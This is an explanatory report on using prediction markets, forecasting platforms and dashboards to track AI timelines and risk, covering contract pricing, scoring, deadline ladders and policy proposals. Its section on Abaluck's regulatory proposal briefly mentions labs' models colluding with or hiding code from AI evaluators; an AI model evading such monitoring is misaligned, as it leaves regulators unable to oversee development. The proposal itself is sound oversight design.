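# Using prediction-market odds to track AI timelines and AI risk

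## Prediction markets, forecasting platforms and AI timelines: the basics

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The most common contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Its price lies between 0 and 100 cents, and people read it as a probability, so 30 cents means roughly a 30% chance. Most of the money goes into sport and elections, but some traders bet on AI, such as which laboratory will have the best model on a given date or the year in which human-level AI will arrive. Other people quote these odds as a gauge of how near advanced AI is and how dangerous it may be.

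An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Someone whose median is mid-2032 thinks the milestone is equally likely to come before or after then. The milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though forecasting questions define the term differently. AI risk is the chance that AI causes serious harm, from a costly accident to human extinction.

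### How a contract works

On the larger exchanges, traders set the price, not the operator. According to the documentation of Polymarket, one of the two best-known exchanges, a market's first price forms when two traders' offers add up to $1. If one person offers 60 cents for a Yes contract and another offers 40 cents for a No, the exchange matches them, takes the dollar and issues one contract of each kind. That dollar covers the full payout, which goes to whoever turns out to be right. Written rules, called resolution criteria, specify what counts as Yes and which sources determine the outcome.

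Suppose a Yes contract, which pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 40% values each contract at 40 cents, so she buys 100 of them for $30. If the event happens, she receives $100 and makes $70. If it doesn't, she loses her $30. By her estimate, her expected profit before fees is 0.4 × $70 − 0.6 × $30 = $10. Roughgarden's Stanford lecture notes, *CS269I*, give the general rule that a person who believes the probability is p should buy Yes whenever it costs less than p and No whenever it costs less than 1 − p. Someone who puts the chance at 20% will take the other side of her trade, paying 70 cents for a No contract that he values at 80 cents.

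Her buying also raises the price. She takes the cheapest offers first; the next seller wants 31 cents, the one after that 32, and she has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 40 cents or her money runs out. If good news later lifts the price to 55 cents, she can sell her 100 contracts for $55 before anyone knows the outcome. Her opinion affects the price in proportion to the money she commits, so traders' opinions don't count equally, and talk of what "the market thinks" can mislead. The economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz use that shorthand in their survey of the field, *Prediction Markets* (2004), but warn that the market's median expectation can differ from the median expectation of its participants.

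A market's displayed odds also need careful reading. Polymarket shows the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller accepts. If the best bid is 34 cents and the best offer is 40, the site shows 37%, although nobody can buy at 37 cents at that moment. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. Robinhood's help page *How event contracts work* gives a price range of 1 to 99 cents, so a contract on those terms cannot show a one-in-a-thousand danger as less than 1%.

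Even a clean price equals a probability only under an assumption that Wolfers and Zitzewitz state as risk neutrality, meaning that traders value a bet at its average payoff, regardless of risk. They find this reasonable for small stakes. It becomes less reasonable when the event itself changes what a dollar is worth to the winner, as an AI that remade the economy might well do.

### Why a price might pool scattered knowledge

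The case for taking these prices seriously goes back to an argument about central planning. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only as "dispersed bits" held by separate people, and that much of it concerns local, temporary circumstances that no statistical office could collect. Prices transmit that knowledge. In his example, a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, and the price of tin rises. Users everywhere then economise on it and makers of substitutes adjust, though hardly any of them know what happened or need to know.

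Hayek was writing about goods that people want to use. A prediction market applies the same mechanism to a contract whose only use is to pay out depending on a fact. Wolfers and Zitzewitz attribute the market's power to the incentives it gives people to reveal what they believe and look for new information, and to the way trading combines their opinions. They argue that not every trader has to be rational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trade, which sets the price. Rational traders have a reason to make that trade because they profit from correcting other people's mistakes.

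They illustrate this with a contract from 2003. The US defence research agency DARPA had planned a market in geopolitical risks, but dropped it after critics attacked it as "terrorism futures". An offshore exchange then listed a contract on whether John Poindexter, the admiral at the centre of the row, would leave his post by the end of August. Early trading implied a 40% chance. On 31 July, the implied chance jumped to around 80% within minutes of the first reports that insiders expected him to resign, hours before the news was widely known. It fell back toward 50% as August passed with no departure date, and closed at 96% on the day he wrote his resignation letter.

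Prediction markets have a respectable record in elections. In the last week before four US presidential elections, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by the University of Iowa, missed the parties' vote shares by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. Results like these won over many economists. Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues (2008), in *Economics: The Promise of Prediction Markets*, a statement with 22 signatories, called the ability of groups to make predictions "a potent research tool" and asked the US government to lift unnecessary restrictions on it.

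Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that the argument holds only under certain conditions. People must be able to tell what the contract means and who has won. This became unclear in 1994, when the Iowa exchange ran a contract on how many Senate seats each party would win, and a Democratic senator became a Republican the day after the election, with some votes still uncounted. People must also have a reason to trade, whether money, fun or the wish to be right, and they must disagree with one another. When a few insiders clearly know more than everyone else, the rest stay away. Contracts on the next Supreme Court retirement drew almost no trading for this reason, despite public interest in the question.

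Above all, traders must have some relevant information, because a market cannot pool knowledge that nobody has. Before and after the invasion of Iraq, public information about weapons of mass destruction was poor, and traders were as wrong as the general public. This condition is especially relevant to AI. Many people know something useful about whether a laboratory will release a model next month, but it is far less clear whether anyone knows much about which year AGI will arrive.

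There is extra reason to doubt low prices. Bettors on horse races overpay for extreme outsiders, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the same pattern on a betting exchange in 2003. A contract that would pay $100 if the S&P 500 ended the year below 600 had a bid of $5 and an offer of $8, while prices in the much larger options market implied it was worth about $1. They concluded that prediction markets will probably do badly on unlikely events, which include many of the AI disasters people would like to track.

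### Real money, play money and no money

People use the name "prediction market" for sites that work quite differently from one another. For example, AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, a reference page last updated in January 2024, lists the site Metaculus but explains that Metaculus is not a market.

Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money exchanges. Traders in the United States can also reach Kalshi through ordinary brokers such as Interactive Brokers. In *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, Radde (2026) put trading on the 2026 US elections at $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections. AI accounts for little of the trading. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus found that sport made up about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and that sport, cryptocurrency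 prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's. The essay counted dozens of AI markets, mostly about which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Their combined volume was $25 million, about 1% of the midterm total.

Manifold is a play-money market where users write most of the questions. They trade in mana, which cannot be converted to cash, according to Manifold's help page. The company tried a sweepstakes with cash prizes for a time, but told investors in a 2025 update that it had closed the sweepstakes and returned to play money. Manifold still has prices, and a trader who thinks a price of 30% is too low will still buy.

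In an early comparison described by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, real-money and play-money prices were about equally accurate over the 2003 American football season. One possible reason is that traders on a play-money site can build up a large balance only by having been right before, whereas anyone can bring outside wealth to a real-money exchange. This result may not carry over to AI, because football offers hundreds of quick, clear results. Prices on the two kinds of site can also diverge, since nobody can buy on one and sell on the other. In August 2003, traders on real-money exchanges put George W. Bush's chance of re-election at 67%, while those on a play-money exchange put it at 50%.

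Metaculus is a forecasting platform where users submit probabilities without buying or staking anything, so it has no prices. The site combines the forecasts into a "community prediction", which Metaculus describes as the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site "is not a prediction market". A forecaster who is sure that AGI will arrive next year still counts only once in the median, whereas on an exchange she could influence the price more by betting more money.

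Forecasting platforms use a scoring rule in place of money, and a poorly chosen rule can reward exaggeration. Suppose a site awarded each forecaster the probability she had given to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the flaw with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but a forecaster who reports 17% averages 0.72 points, while one who reports 5% averages 0.80. Metaculus instead bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the honest forecast averages −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54. A rule is called "proper" if honest forecasts get the best average score.

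This report also refers often to expert surveys and forecasting tournaments. In an expert survey, AI researchers or other specialists give probabilities or dates for AI developments, usually without having their forecasts scored afterwards. In a forecasting tournament, chosen participants compete to forecast the answers to a fixed set of questions and receive scores, and sometimes prizes, for accuracy.

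### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast is hard to judge. If a site gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the 70% may still have been right. It is easier to judge many forecasts together. They are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on. Metaculus reports that its community prediction is calibrated.

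Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. If three of ten questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 30% to every one is perfectly calibrated but has told her readers nothing about which three. The Brier score also takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. Her score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21, while a forecaster who gives 90% to the three that happen and 10% to the other seven scores 0.01. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

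Anyone scoring a market must also choose which price to use, because the price keeps changing. The Asterisk essay used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so a Brier score of 0.10 on one site and 0.15 on another does not show that the first site is better at forecasting.

Calibration is hard to check for AGI forecasts because AGI will arrive at most once, so there are no past arrivals to compare with a 70% forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and cautions that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event. A site's record is some reason to trust its AGI date, but a weaker one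 than for next month's inflation figure.

### Why people want a running number

Market odds are appealing largely because they update quickly. Large expert surveys come out about once a year and standing panels at best monthly, while news about AI arrives every week. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading laboratories released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly assessment first published in January 2025, needed two interim updates that year because the technology had advanced. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date moved 13 years earlier between rounds, and the survey could not show whether the change was gradual or came in the weeks after a particular release. Market prices and community predictions are recorded daily, and Sarma and colleagues find that such platforms react to new information faster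 than annual surveys do.

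## Dashboards that exist and dashboards that have been proposed

A forecasting dashboard is a web page that gathers running forecasts from several questions or sites, sometimes with a combined figure at the top. In 2022, Metaforecast, a search tool for forecasts, let users assemble questions into dashboards and embed them in articles. The site Global Guessing carried one on global markets and inflation. These dashboards only listed questions. Some newer dashboards about AI combine forecasts from several questions into a single date for AGI, and under one proposal, a dashboard's reading could halt a laboratory's work.

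### Tracking the date of AGI

Nathan Young of the software firm Goodheart Labs built the AGI Timelines Dashboard, which Scott Alexander featured in a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The dashboard combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a median year for AGI and an 80% interval, a range that should have an 80% chance of containing the true date. *Timeline*, a reference page on AGI predictions, recorded the dashboard's median as 2031 on 23 May 2026, with an interval from 2027 to 2043.

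The questions behind that median cover different events. Some concern general AI as Metaculus defines it, and others concern a Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. Even on Metaculus alone, the median forecast in mid-2026 was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one, which must also handle robotics. The average of those two dates is April 2029, which isn't the forecast for either system. The combined year therefore gives a rough idea of what forecasters expect, but nobody could later check it against a particular event.

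Different sites can also disagree at the same time. Early in 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 47% chance of AGI before 2028, while the Metaculus median for general AI was mid-2030. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI during 2025 at 24% and 27%, while Manifold's traders gave a 14% chance that AGI would arrive that year. The difference makes sense because a company can announce AGI for publicity without having built it. A dashboard that averaged the two kinds of question would hide that distinction.

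No one is required to act when the combined date changes. In an older profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, Young wrote that he wanted to draw attention to forecasts about AI risk and biological risk so that decision-makers would be more likely to discuss these risks. He added that he was unsure whether prediction markets would be a good indicator in practice.

Other trackers use individuals' forecasts instead of market odds. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots 15 sets of AGI forecasts, most of them from named researchers, at four points between 2023 and April 2026. Most moved to earlier dates up to 2025, and several then moved later during that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The chart applies one definition of AGI to every forecast, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more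 cheaply than people, though its author concedes that this is a stretch for some of the researchers. The company Q16 is collecting experts' estimates of when superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) will arrive. It has published a preliminary figure and asked readers what would make it relevant to their decisions.

### Forecasts for people planning around jobs

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is meant for a more specific audience of policymakers, educators, employers and career planners. It shows continuously updated forecasts of how AI will change the US labour market, including employment in particular occupations, wages, hours worked and the prospects of recent graduates. Metaculus launched it with two charities, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The forecasts come from a tournament of 93 questions. One is how much the number of employed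 software developers will have changed by 2030 and by 2035.

In the first round, Metaculus forecasters expected total US employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official projections, expected it to grow by about 3%. The forecasters also expected the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2%. Metaculus wants institutions that plan around the official projection to see this gap and reconsider. A training agency could stop preparing people for an occupation that the Bureau expects to grow and the forecasters expect to shrink. Some forecasts are harder to act on. In a discussion for the website Lawfare, Frazier and Turan (2026) cover a "wage paradox" in which wages rise while jobs disappear, so a student who looked only at pay could choose an occupation that is losing jobs. Turan is the chief executive of Metaculus.

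*AI Employment Futures*, a personal dashboard, reuses questions from other sites. It shows unemployment contracts from Kalshi ($189,000 traded) and Polymarket ($64,000 traded), a Metaculus forecast of 6.19% unemployment in 2027, and a Manifold price of 44% for a visible AI-driven break in the economy by 2028. Reusing questions makes the dashboard easy to build, but a bookkeeper can learn little about the outlook for her own job from national unemployment figures.

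### A proposal to fund markets on AI's effects

In 2026, the economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh proposed real-money markets on much the same subject as the Hub. In their Empiricrafting essay, *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, they ask AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists to fund the markets. They argue that experts disagree so widely about AI and the economy partly because few have a financial reason to work out which jobs will shrink, and when. Economists can earn money for taking part in a survey, but they lose nothing if their answers are wrong.

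The essay describes Metaculus' labour contests as having few participants and small rewards. A Metaculus employee replied underneath that the tournament has a $35,000 prize pool, including $30,000 for accuracy, and that a team of paid professional forecasters from the top 0.2% of its community also contributes. These payments give some forecasters a reason to try, but the complaint still has some force, because $30,000 spread over 93 questions is about $320 each. On 5 June 2026, the median question on the Hub had 27 active human forecasters, compared with about 1,900 on Metaculus' question about the arrival of general AI. Metaculus calls a question "well-populated" only if it has 60 or more.

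A typical contract under the Empiricrafting proposal would pay out if official statistics showed employment in a given occupation below a set level in a set year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already publishes annual figures for about 830 occupations, and the economists suggest horizons of one, two and five years. They also want contracts on what AI can do, such as its score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 or whether it can pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If prices on the two sets of contracts implied rapid progress in capabilities but little change in employment, traders would be betting that businesses will take a long time to adopt the technology.

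The intended users are students choosing what to study, firms deciding whom to hire and governments deciding how to help people who lose their jobs. Retraining a bookkeeper takes years and is worth paying for only if the new occupation still exists when the retraining ends. Longer unemployment benefits make more sense for someone between jobs than for someone whose occupation is disappearing.

The economists set four conditions for making such contracts workable. Anyone must be able to check the outcome, the statistics must continue in the same form, no trader should be able to influence them, and people must care enough to trade. They reject a contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double, because nobody can observe the cause. A contract on the number of employed bookkeepers avoids this problem, but it cannot distinguish the effect of AI from that of a recession. The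 distinction matters a good deal to a government choosing between temporary support and retraining, though hardly at all to a student deciding whether to become a bookkeeper.

Unemployment contracts have not yet attracted enough interest. The economists think sponsors could fix this by paying traders to post offers that others can accept, though they don't know how much this would cost. One commenter objected that a few large sponsors with similar views could produce a price that looked certain but added no new information. Sponsors would not set the price, so this worry applies mainly if the traders they attract also think alike.

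### A forecast that could halt development

The most ambitious proposal would use AI forecasters instead of a public market. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Abaluck (2026), proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI models as "evaluators", with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each evaluator would independently estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratory carried on as planned. A dashboard would show the estimates, and a rule fixed in advance would combine them, perhaps by taking the highest.

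If the combined figure crossed a threshold, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing development while people audited the laboratory's safety. Work could resume once the forecast danger of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Abaluck contrasts this with existing "if-then" policies, which require safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous capability. He argues that by then the dangerous step may already have happened without anyone measuring it.

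Each forecast would need wording as precise as a Polymarket or Kalshi contract. His example supposes that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The evaluators must estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause. That last requirement has the same problem as the Cheerios contract, because although counting deaths would be possible, deciding what part a particular model played could take investigators years.

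An AI forecaster can update constantly and consider questions that would never attract enough traders. Abaluck would still give it market prices, and he suggests that laboratories run internal markets in which employees must trade with money the company gives them. In his analysis of ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasting, the best models do as well as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. He therefore wants superforecasters to supplement the models until the models match them.

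He would first test the evaluators on more frequent events, such as model release dates and benchmark scores, to see whether they deserve trust. Good results would show that inside access helps, but they would be weaker evidence that the evaluators can forecast unprecedented disasters. The most important warnings are also hard to check, because if a high forecast leads the regulator to block a release, the condition "if this model is released" never comes true and nobody can score the forecast.

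The proposal's success would also depend heavily on whether laboratories and their models cooperate. Abaluck proposes penalties for companies that hide information. To make collusion harder, he also proposes using evaluators of different origins whose identities the laboratories would not know. He admits that regulators probably cannot entirely prevent an advanced model from hiding code from the evaluators. He says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but leaves open whether 1% or 0.1% should be enough.

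A regulator would ideally want to know how much a pause reduces the danger, which differs from the danger if development continues. Conditional markets, where bets are refunded unless a stated condition comes true, don't reliably measure that reduction either. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which economic growth would be 3 percentage points higher under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. There is also a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would add 5 points to growth under either party and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Conditional markets would then show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points, because Republicans would be more likely to win when oil had already raised expected growth.

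Alexander suggests a second pair of markets on what the first pair's prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, so the expected difference between those prices is the full 3 points. The remedy works less well if the people making the decision know something traders don't, as a lab deciding whether to release a model usually does. The release would suggest that the lab thought the model was safe, so a public market could show a low risk of disaster "if released" even when releasing it added a lot of risk. This would be less of a problem for evaluators who could read the lab's records.

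### Why thriving markets have changed so little

In January 2026, Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that the monthly volume of prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars. He had expected large markets on important events to revolutionise society, and asked why they had not. One market, with about $6 million at stake, gave a 20% chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month. Alexander found the number helpful for judging how serious the protests in Iran were, but news articles about the protests didn't mention it.

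Dan Schwarz, the former Metaculus chief technology officer who wrote the Asterisk essay, approached the same problem by asking who needs these forecasts. He identified five uses and sorted about 6,800 potentially useful Kalshi and Polymarket contracts among them.

| Use | Example | Markets | Trading volume |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Monitoring risks | Will a US bank fail by 31 January? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
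| Interpreting news | Does a war make a recession more likely? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Planning around policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Checking leaders' claims | Will a threatened strike on Iran happen? | 184 | $173 million |
| Producing new information | When will AI reach a milestone? | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI |

Alexander's simplest explanation is that people have not caught on yet. This is becoming less true of wars and other geopolitical risks. Asterisk lists reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal that quote market odds, and Schwarz thinks energy traders and shipping companies benefit from those odds. But he has not seen journalists learn from a market about a story they had missed. An event usually has to be well known before enough people will bet on it, so an AI danger that few people had noticed would probably not attract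 many traders.

Another possibility is that probabilities rarely change what people do. Alexander imagines an official who would adjust her plans only slightly if the chance of a leader's fall were 40% instead of 20%. Metaculus offers some support, since Asterisk reports that the site has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years with "minimal institutional impact". Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets also failed to find institutional users, but they are weaker evidence because a hospital had good reason to ignore them. They averaged only $8,000 of trading each, and one gave a 3% chance to a rise in German cases that then happened. Individuals do sometimes act on a forecast. Schwarz cancelled a trip in February 2020 after learning about the virus from Metaculus, and avoided being stranded.

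Alexander also wonders whether society has improved without anyone noticing, because people now make fewer overconfident claims about the news. He calls this very optimistic and offers no evidence for it.

His last explanation is that the exchanges ask the wrong questions. He cares about questions such as whether current methods will lead to AGI, whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers did not intend), and whether selling chips to China will help it win the AI race. These take years to settle, depend on other events or resist a clear resolution, while sports questions are easy and profitable. Schwarz's findings support this. He writes in Asterisk that today's AI contracts are too poor to help someone choose a model, a supplier or a regulation. Still, better questions are unlikely to be enough. Metaculus has asked long-range and conditional questions for years, and institutions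 have mostly not used the answers. That is a problem for the Labor Hub and the proposed job markets, which both depend on people choosing to consult them. Abaluck's plan would avoid it by requiring a regulator to respond.

Alexander would like a real-money exchange where users write the questions, decide the outcomes and earn a share of the trading. He reports in Astral Codex Ten that when he asked Polymarket's staff for this, they cited regulation and the risk of badly written rules. If no such exchange appears, he expects AI forecasters to take over, since they could answer any question for pennies. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would match the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Alexander returned to AI forecasters in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which draws on Metaculus' contests between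 AI systems and people.

Schwarz also expects AI to matter more than the exchanges, but for a different reason. He argues in Asterisk that the world already has more good forecasts than it uses, and that chatbots can deliver them to people who would never visit a prediction market. A chatbot can also explain its reasoning and answer follow-up questions. Schwarz runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. He does think markets will remain better than private chatbot conversations at creating common knowledge. Groups often act on what all their members know the others know, and a price in the newspaper can create that shared awareness.

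## How prices become a timeline, and how to read its movement

A single yes-or-no contract cannot show when an event is expected, so exchanges list several contracts on the same event with different deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of Polymarket's prices, calls such a set a "deadline ladder". Turning a ladder into a date takes some subtraction and one assumption, and the date can move even when nobody has changed their mind.

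### From prices to a median date

Suppose that on 1 January 2026, contracts on AGI arriving before 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2033 cost 8, 20, 45 and 60 cents. If AGI arrives before 2027, it also arrives before 2028, so the 20-cent price includes the 8 cents for the earlier deadline. Subtracting each price from the next gives the probability that AGI arrives between the two deadlines.

| Contract | Price | Period | Probability |
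|---|---:|---|---:|
| AGI before 2027 | 8¢ | 2026 | 8% |
| AGI before 2028 | 20¢ | 2027 | 12% |
| AGI before 2030 | 45¢ | 2028–2029 | 25% |
| AGI before 2033 | 60¢ | 2030–2032 | 15% |
| No contract | – | 2033 or later, or never | 40% |

The probability of AGI is 45% by the start of 2030 and 60% by the start of 2033, so it passes 50%, the median, somewhere in between. The prices don't show how the additional 15 percentage points are divided among those three years. If each year gets five points, the median is the start of 2031. Fan and colleagues instead assume that an event has the same chance of happening each day as long as it hasn't happened yet, which would put the median in late November 2030. The two assumptions give medians only five weeks apart, but the gap between deadlines leaves much more uncertainty, because these prices are compatible with any median from the start of 2030 to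 the end of 2032.

Fan and colleagues also separate whether an event will happen from when. Here, the last contract gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives before 2033. Dividing the other prices by 60% gives the timing if AGI does arrive by then: a 13% chance that it comes before 2027, 33% before 2028 and 75% before 2030. The median on that condition is October 2028. Both this date and the unconditional median, January 2031, are correct readings of the same four prices, so a dashboard needs to state which one it shows.

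Ladder prices are a less reliable guide to when an event will happen than to whether it will. In 338 ladders on geopolitical conflicts, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, traders put the chance of a strike by the end of the year at 75%, but the chance of one by 28 February at only 20%. Fan and colleagues checked prices on the day before each of 50 events to find the earliest deadline priced at 50 cents or more. In 42 cases, that deadline fell a median of 18 days after the event. In the other eight, no deadline reached 50 cents. AGI ladders run for years instead of weeks, and there is little reason to expect their dates to be more accurate.

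### What breaks the conversion

If "before 2030" cost 18 cents and "before 2028" cost 20, subtraction would give AGI a −2% chance of arriving in 2028 or 2029. On a single exchange, traders can profit from such a mistake. Someone who buys Yes on "before 2030" for 18 cents and No on "before 2028" for 80 cents spends 98 cents and collects at least $1 whatever happens. Fan and colleagues found a later deadline more than 2 cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days they examined. Such mistakes may be more common in AGI markets, since 2 cents is a poor return on money tied up for two years. When a dashboard combines deadlines from several sites that define AGI differently, the same trade no longer guarantees a profit, so traders can't be relied on to correct the prices.

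Software can correct the order with isotonic regression, which finds the nearest set of prices that never falls from one deadline to the next. In this case it would set both contracts to 19 cents. The corrected prices would imply no chance of AGI in 2028 or 2029, which probably no trader believes.

The remaining 40% causes a different problem, because it covers every date from 2033 onwards as well as the possibility that AGI never arrives. This doesn't affect the median, which falls before 2033. But the top of an 80% interval is the date by which the probability reaches 90%, and that date depends on the dashboard's assumptions rather than on traders' bets. Between 2030 and 2033, the prices imply a chance of about 10% a year that AGI arrives if it hasn't already. If that rate continued, the probability would reach 90% around the start of 2046. At half the rate, it would take until 2059. If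 AGI had more than a 10% chance of never arriving, the probability would never reach 90%.

An average of medians from unlike questions does not correspond to any market's prices. Suppose a dashboard averages a median of 2028 for passing a Turing test with a median of 2034 for general AI that includes robotics, and displays 2031. When a machine passes the test, that question closes and drops out of the average. The displayed date then moves from 2031 to 2034, even though AI has advanced.

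### Movement without news

Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance of five years without it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so on 1 January 2026 a contract on AGI before 2031 should cost 41 cents. A year passes with no AGI and no news about it. Four years remain, 1 − 0.9⁴ is 34%, and the contract costs 34 cents. The price has fallen 7 cents even though traders hold the same view as before, so a reader who saw only the fall might wrongly conclude that they had become more sceptical.

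Other ways of presenting the same belief behave differently:

| Measure | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed date: AGI before 2031 | 41% | 34% | 27% |
| Rolling horizon: AGI within five years of today | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Median date | July 2032 | July 2033 | July 2034 |

If the expected wait for AGI stays the same, the median date moves a year later every year. Subtracting today's date from the median therefore helps to show whether the wait itself has changed. A forecaster who moves from July 2032 to January 2033 over an uneventful year has chosen a later date, but now expects to wait six years instead of six and a half. The passage of time may partly explain some of the moves to later dates that FutureSearch recorded during 2025.

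The rolling figure stays at 41% only because the yearly chance is constant. In the four-contract ladder, the chance of AGI within two years is 20% on 1 January 2026. If 2026 passes without AGI, the 8 points for that year disappear and the other 92 scale up to 100. The chance of AGI within two years then rises to 27%, because the window now includes 2028, which traders already considered more likely than 2026. The median also moves from January to October 2031. So even without any news, the two-year chance makes AGI look closer while the median makes it look further away.

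Fan and colleagues would like exchanges to display a rolling figure calculated from the whole ladder. They compared these figures with single contracts as warnings of an event within seven days. When each method caught half of the events, 26.5% of the ladder's warnings were right, compared with 21.1% of the single contract's. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026), which proposes a way to detect insider trading, measures price moves on deadline contracts against a baseline that assumes a constant daily chance of the event. A dashboard could do the same and report only the movement beyond what the passage of time would produce.

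### Why a sound price has no predictable drift

Selling the contract now at 41 cents has no expected profit, even though the price will fall to about 34 cents if AGI doesn't arrive during the year. There is a 10% chance that AGI does arrive, in which case the contract pays 100 cents. The contract's expected value is therefore 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 34.4, or about 41 cents, the same as today's price.

In general, the possible future prices of a sound contract, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its current price. If they averaged more, traders would buy until the difference disappeared, at least when interest on their money is negligible. Mathematicians call a price series with this property a martingale. A price can still fall on most days, as long as a rare large rise makes up for it. The rule doesn't apply to a rolling horizon, which refers to a new event each day, or to a median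 date, which in the example drifts later as long as AGI hasn't arrived.

The same rule applies to a person's own beliefs. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes people who become much more worried each time a company releases an impressive model such as GPT-4. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but someone who already expects the next model to be alarming should be more worried now.

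A run of moves in one direction isn't proof of a mistake, though. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026*, a post that accompanies FutureSearch's chart, notes that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update". The forecasters who all shortened their timelines in early 2026 would have broken this rule only if they could have predicted in January that they would do so. They may simply have been reacting to the same surprising progress.

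### How much movement is too much

A price can swing too much even if it doesn't drift. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

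Their example is a bet that two fair coins will both land heads. The probability starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the total movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty. For the AGI contract, the expected movement over the first year is 0.1 × 0.59² + 0.9 × 0.066², or about 0.039, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount on average.

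Small changes should therefore be common unless most of the news arrives in large jumps. A 10% forecast has an uncertainty of 0.09, which equals 900 one-point moves at 0.0001 each. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* makes this point about AI risk. A commenter objected that real events need not resemble a random walk of small steps. The price of the constant-chance contract, for example, falls slowly for years and then may jump to $1 in a day.

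Movement well above the expected amount suggests that people overreact to news or forget the evidence behind their earlier forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin studied forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical questions and found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about the right amount once the economists removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. In a market with few trades, such noise can account for most of the movement on a chart.

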